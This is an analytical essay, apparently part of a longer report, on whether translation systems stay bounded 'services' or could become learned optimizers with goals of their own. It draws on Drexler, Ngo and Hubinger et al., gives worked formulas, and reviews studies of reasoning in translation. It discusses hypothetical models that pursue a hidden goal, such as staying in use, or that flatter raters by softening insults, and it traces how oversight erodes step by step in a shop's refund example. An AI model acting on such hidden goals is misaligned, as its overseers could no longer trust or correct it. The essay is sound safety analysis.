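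General models can also do a different task instead of translating. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google Translate's Gemini-based mode sometimes answered a text instead of translating it, while the older mode did not. A model that departs from its task in a text box gives the user an unwanted sentence, but an assistant with tools could send an unwanted message or delete a file.

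None of these failures looks strategic, since the model gains nothing by refusing and an extra translation of "doctor" serves no plan. But the refusals qualify Drexler's fourth step, in which he expected optimization to remove any computation that did not improve the translation. Developers of general assistants deliberately train them to consider whether a text could do harm, and the models still do this when someone only wants a translation.

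### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that AI would remain a collection of separate services. People use most of the same mental faculties for every task, so he thought it would be more efficient to build those faculties into one system than into many. If that system could also learn new tasks quickly, it would no longer need retraining for each one. Language models have largely borne this out, and Drexler's own revision concedes much of it. The best reply is that a shared model doesn't imply a shared goal. The same network can translate a letter for one user and write a program for another, and neither job requires information about the other or depends on how it turns out. However, the network translating the letter still has all the abilities it uses to write programs.

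Ngo summed up his criticism as a dilemma. The more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Translation largely avoids the first problem, because translating better requires more knowledge but not more control over anything. Ngo accepted that many services could be naturally bounded and concerned only with the current job. He was more worried about a system that coordinates other services over long periods, which would need broad knowledge, the ability to plan and a great deal of influence. Drexler's translation example gives little reason to think that such a system would be safe.

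Many tasks are also hard to divide into parts. Ngo wrote that he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and a translator has to do the same with a novel. If one service translated the dialogue and another the descriptions, the characters in a German translation might switch between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie* for no reason. But a bounded task can still be large. A single system can read and translate the whole novel, and its job ends when the translation is finished. In his talk, Drexler imagined a system that translates entire books.

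Scott Alexander raised a different doubt in a review of Drexler's report. He agreed that even a superintelligent Google Translate would be just a translation app, with no wish to become better at translating. But he wondered how far one can separate intelligence from agency, since people constantly decide what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek. Good translators make such choices too. Hofstadter understood the remark about the South Study only because he searched for the phrase and followed up what he found.

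A translation system can look things up without making such decisions. The one that Conia and colleagues built always searches Wikidata in the same way. This works for book titles, but a fixed search would often miss an obscure allusion. A system that chooses its own searches would probably do better, but it would also be more like an agent. Drexler could accept this, since he expected many services to be agents with bounded tasks. A company could let the system read web pages but not post anything, and give it ten minutes per chapter. The system would then make plans, but only about how to translate the chapter.

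Ngo also complained that "service" is a vague term. It is clear enough for a program that returns a French version of an English letter. But suppose a shop uses a language model to translate complaints from abroad. An employee reads each translation, writes a reply and has the model translate that too. Later the shop lets the model draft the replies, then stops checking the replies and lets the model issue refunds. Each change saves time, and nobody ever decides to replace a translator with an agent.

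Ngo expected this kind of pressure to remove people wherever they no longer improve the result, and Alexander thought that people would eventually build agents because agents get more done. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that combining services into a system with an unlimited goal, such as maximizing a company's value, would be dangerous. Drexler's example can be defended on the grounds that translating the complaints is still a bounded task, but that doesn't make the refunds safe. The shop would have to assess the combined system separately and could, for instance, require an employee to approve any refund over 50 euros.

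A reader commenting on the *Book Review* suggested that Google might one day train its translator continuously on new conversations. The translator's output would then affect what people write, and therefore what it learns next. It would no longer be a fixed function, and a translation job would have consequences after the output was delivered. Another commenter, who was doing doctoral research on the subject, replied that such feedback does not automatically make a system want to influence the world.

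Drexler's report suggests the more practical answer of keeping development separate from use. The translator people use stays the same from one job to the next, while developers collect reports of its mistakes, train a new version and test it before release. This prevents the system from changing unnoticed during use, but developers can still teach it the wrong thing. If users who can't read the source give higher ratings to polite translations, the next version may learn to soften insults. This could happen without any part of the system planning it, and even though the system still outputs only text.

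## Could training on translation alone produce a system that optimizes internally?

Training could conceivably give a translation system more than bad habits, such as softening insults. It could also produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discussed when this might happen and suggested that developers might make it less likely by keeping AI systems to highly restricted tasks, like those of Drexler's services. Translation only partly fits this description, because the form of the task is restricted but the texts can be about anything.

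### What a learned optimizer is

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a criterion represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves and picks the most promising one fits this definition. A bottle cap does a good job of keeping water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

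Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, so the training process is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. The trained network usually doesn't run a search of its own, but it could. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer". They compare training to evolution, which selected both plants and people for successful reproduction. Plants rely on fixed responses, while people make plans and sometimes choose not to have children.

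A learned optimizer's criterion can therefore differ from the one used in training. In one example, a program is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The program may learn to look for red things instead of doors. It would do perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors it would head for red objects instead. Similarly, a translation model trained on ratings might search for the version a rater would like best, which is not always the most accurate one.

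Good translations can't show whether a system is an optimizer, because the definition concerns how the system works inside. A network with a large stock of learned responses and a network that compares alternatives could produce the same French sentence.

### Why varied tasks might favour search

Finding a good response can happen during training or during use. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training can supply everything the system needs. Chess has far too many positions for this, and the best chess programs in 2019 combined trained networks with a hand-written search. The search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to find rules that work in every position.

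Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a simple mathematical model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Choosing one of eight options, for example, takes three bits. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different instances of the task, each of which needs a completely distinct policy, or way of responding.
- P is the total optimization that training applies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
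- x is the optimization that the trained system does for itself in each instance.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a system capable of x.

The rest of P goes into preparing responses in advance, and training has to spread it over all N instances. The system's own search does not have to be shared out in this way, because the system applies all of it to the current instance. The total for each instance is therefore

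(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training picks the x that makes this as large as possible. It cannot spend more than it has, so f(x) can be at most P. The system's computing power also puts a ceiling on x.

The paper doesn't specify f. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. As N grows, the total is largest at x = N/2 until x reaches 100, where the ability to search uses all of P.

| N | Best x | Prepared in advance, per instance | Total | Total without any search |
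|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds almost nothing. With 200, it provides the whole total and doubles what training could achieve without it.

The result depends on the invented requirement for search, which is very low when there is only a little search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place, whereas training usually proceeds by small improvements. Suppose that any search at all requires an extra 2,000. Variety still favours search, but only when there is a lot of it. With ten instances, the best choice is no search, and with a hundred, search raises the total only from 100 to 105. With 200, it raises the total from 50 to about 89.

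### How many instances does translation have?

If each translation direction counts as one instance, a network that translates only from English into French has N = 1, and the formula predicts practically no search. A system that translates between any two of a hundred languages has N = 9,900, well above the value at which search predominates in the table. If every text counts as an instance, N has no practical limit.

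Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition of N is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels. They suggest holding N constant at every level but one and considering how variety changes at that level. This lets us say that a translator of all English texts faces more variety than one that handles only weather forecasts, but it doesn't give a value of N for either.

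The assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy is a bigger problem. Most French adjectives follow their nouns, whether in contracts, jokes or chemistry papers, and the difference between *fleuve* and *rivière* matters across texts about rivers. Even separate language pairs have much in common. Google's multilingual network could translate from Portuguese into Spanish after training only on pairs that included English.

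One can add this overlap to the formula. If s is the share of the advance preparation that helps with every instance, the total becomes

(P − f(x)) × (s + (1 − s)/N) + x

If s is 10 percent, the bracket with s is almost exactly 0.1 for a billion texts, the same as 1/N for ten instances in the original formula. With the original cost of x², the best x is again 5, out of a total of 1,002.5. The 10 percent is invented too, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that instances have nothing in common.

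The overlap doesn't remove the argument altogether. Both versions of the formula treat all optimization as interchangeable, so a lot of preparation in grammar could make up for a lack of preparation for a particular pun. But a translator with perfect French grammar may still have no idea how to translate the pun. The argument for search is therefore stronger for texts unlike anything in the training data than for translation on average.

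### Needing facts is not the same as needing search

Chess has a few pages of rules but requires an enormous amount of search. Translating the sentence about the Yerres requires an obscure fact and a choice between two words, *fleuve* and *rivière*. Search would hardly help, because a system that tried both words would still have to know where the Yerres ends to pick one, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need to try both.

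This also casts doubt on another of the model's assumptions, that f(x), the optimization power needed to produce a system that searches, is roughly independent of N. Hubinger and colleagues assume this because they treat optimization as a general method that works the same way everywhere. But how well a search works depends on how well it compares candidates, and comparing translations takes knowledge of both languages and of the subject. A system that searched well across every kind of text would need nearly all the knowledge that a system without search needs, so producing its ability to search would take more optimization power as the texts became more varied.

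Sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase require some reasoning, but again there are only two candidates. A song translator has much more reason to search. The French version has to rhyme, fit the melody and keep the meaning, so changing the last word of one line may force a change to the line before it. The translator tries out endings and backtracks when one fails. Subtitles with a strict character limit can pose a similar problem. Such tasks are probably a small part of what people ask machines to translate.

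### Other influences on training

Training might also produce a learned optimizer because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler than the answers it finds. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where a general method for solving mazes may take less space to write down than every turn of the correct path. This applies only partly to translation, because grammar can be compressed into rules, which don't require search, and many facts can't be compressed at all. For example, the French title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *L'Attrape-cœurs*, which can't be worked out from the English title by reasoning.

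Texts also describe people with purposes. To choose the right French pronoun for "they feared violence", a system has to represent in some way why councilmen would refuse a permit. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other people's optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. This is possible but speculative, because a network can use the fact that councilmen fear violence without having any fears or aims, just as it can use the fact that trophies go into suitcases.

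Limits on computation, by contrast, discourage internal optimization. If training penalizes slow answers, it favors working out responses in advance over leaving that work to the trained system. Most users want translations quickly and cheaply, and the small models in Firefox have little computing power to spare for comparing alternatives. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a learned optimizer appears anyway, such a penalty may make it more likely to aim at a simple substitute for the intended goal, because that takes less computation.

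### Search outside the network

In ordinary translation systems, a short program written by people searches for a translation, usually by beam search, which keeps a few partial translations at each step. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such built-in optimization might reduce the benefit of learning to optimize. Developers can also inspect the search program and switch it off.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences according to a Transformer network. The search extends one partial translation at a time and abandons it as soon as it becomes less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because every added piece lowers the probability.

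| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable next piece | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Long translations are at a disadvantage because the program multiplies the probabilities of their pieces. If each of 20 pieces has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would be more probable. Beam search usually avoided this result only because it failed to find the empty translation. A larger network had the same problem with 25.8 percent of sentences.

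Stahlberg and Byrne also tried forcing exact search to match the length of the human translation. With this hint about length, exact search did slightly better than beam search, scoring 37.9 BLEU compared with 37.0 on the roughly half of the sentences they could test. The experiment shows that searching harder can make translations much worse when the criterion is flawed, but it doesn't show whether these old networks searched internally.

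Developers can also use a different criterion. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a method where a model generates many complete translations and a second network, trained to estimate quality, selects the best. The Amsterdam team's 142 comparisons per text are a more elaborate version of this method. Here too, the developers choose both the search method and the criterion.

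### Do reasoning steps help?

Many language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. This lets them do more computation and refer back to intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned optimizers. If translation rewarded search strongly, these models should translate much better when they reason first.

Early results were discouraging. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested four models on translation from English into nine languages. The table gives average scores on XCOMET-XL, a neural metric where higher is better.

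| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |

In their written reasoning, the models mostly translated the text part by part, in order, without considering alternatives. To measure this, Rajaee and colleagues counted the words "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a second attempt. Command A Reasoning used them 1.56 times per text on average, and the other three models hardly ever used them. This measure is crude because a model can reconsider a translation without using either word.

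They then trained Command A Reasoning on 28,000 examples in which the reasoning was a draft followed by corrections for accuracy and fluency. Its score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. Training on the same translations without the reasoning raised the score to 81.5, so most of the gain came from better examples. Good material for this training was also scarce. When a translation model revised its drafts of 320,000 documents, fewer than one in ten improved substantially, apparently because the first draft was usually already good.

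Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found that reasoning made little difference to translation quality. They tested six Qwen3 models on translation from English into ten languages, using MetricX, which estimates errors on a scale from 0 to 25. Reasoning usually changed the score by less than 0.5, and the results without it were slightly better overall. They also trained a small model on written explanations of how to translate each sentence, which worked no better than ordinary training. Reasoning that contained draft translations improved results by up to 3.5 BLEU. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that for general models the benefit of longer reasoning soon levels off, and that forcing a model to keep reasoning makes its translations worse. Models trained further for a particular field gained more from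 reasoning when translating texts in that field.

Other results from 2026 are more favourable to reasoning. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning in 54 target languages. With reasoning, the average MetricX error fell from 3.58 to 3.32 for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and from 6.65 to 6.25 for Qwen3-32B. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then compared the results with the originals. It reports that reasoning reliably improved the translations. Translating back can hide mistakes, as Google's literal version of "comes in pairs" showed, but that would not obviously favour models that reason.

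Tencent's 2026 comparison found the largest gains. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by about 9 points on the WMT texts and by more than 21 on translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Those texts are harder than most earlier tests, the model is newer, and language models did the judging, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the larger gains. The results do show that reasoning can improve translation.

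Prompting a model to translate in several steps seems to help mainly because it lets the model revise. *Please Translate Again* (Wu, Aycock and Monz, 2025) compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One asked for an analysis of the text's difficulties, then a draft, then corrections. The other asked for a translation and then told the model to translate again. The second method generally worked as well or better. Most of the improvement came from the first revision, and later ones added little. Trying again and keeping an improvement is a form of search, but two or three attempts are far fewer than the thousands of positions a chess program may examine.

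### Why written reasoning doesn't reveal a hidden goal

A model's written reasoning is part of its output and may not accurately describe how it arrived at a translation. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes in the written reasoning that accompanied 700 translations from each of two small models. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one mistake in 72.8 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 80.1 percent for Ministral-3-8B. The true figures are probably lower, because bilingual checkers who reviewed a sample of Qwen3-8B's translations confirmed 93 percent of the flagged mistakes for Urdu but only half for Spanish.

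Some of the mistakes in the written steps clearly reached the translation. For a sentence about a chick's down, Qwen3-8B's steps settled on the Spanish word *plumilla*, the nib of a pen, instead of *plumón*, and the translation used the same word. But when Bao and Carpuat removed the faulty steps and had the model translate again, the errors did not decrease significantly, so the steps evidently had only a limited influence on the result.

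If a model's reasoning were completely accurate, and it compared three drafts and chose the best, it would come close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, but its goal would be a good translation of the text in the prompt. Drexler's argument allows for that, since such a goal ends with the job. It would be worrying if, in one job after another, a model compared outputs by their effect on something else, such as its chances of staying in use. A list of alternative translations for "pen" is not evidence of this. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed search would come with a coherent goal, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

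A model that writes no reasoning could still compare alternatives within its layers. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to look inside the network, as they did when they swapped the concepts of a lemon and a book between prompts. They might look for separate representations of *fleuve* and *rivière*, each with something that works as a score, and then check whether changing a score changes which word the model chooses. A positive result would show only that the network searches. To establish that it had a goal of its own, researchers would also have to show that the scores sometimes favour a worse translation, and do so for the same purpose across many different texts.

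Hubinger and colleagues made a theoretical case and did not report a learned optimizer in a translation system. They expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given system was one without a precise definition and with little insight into how networks work. The later experiments on reasoning in translation compared translations or examined the written steps, so they provide only indirect evidence about learned optimizers. The gains from reasoning are mostly small, which suggests that training on translation offers little reward for extensive search, at least with ordinary texts. The results for Tibetan and Uyghur make this less certain for difficult texts.

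Many current translators did not learn from translation alone. Cohere's and Tencent's models, for instance, were general language models before their developers specialised them for translation. Predicting every kind of text is a far more varied task than translating, so by the 2019 argument a learned optimizer is more likely to arise during that earlier training. Later training on translation would not necessarily remove it, just as Tower+ did not lose its ability to write programs. The suggestion about restricted tasks therefore applies best to systems like NLLB, whose developers trained them only to translate.
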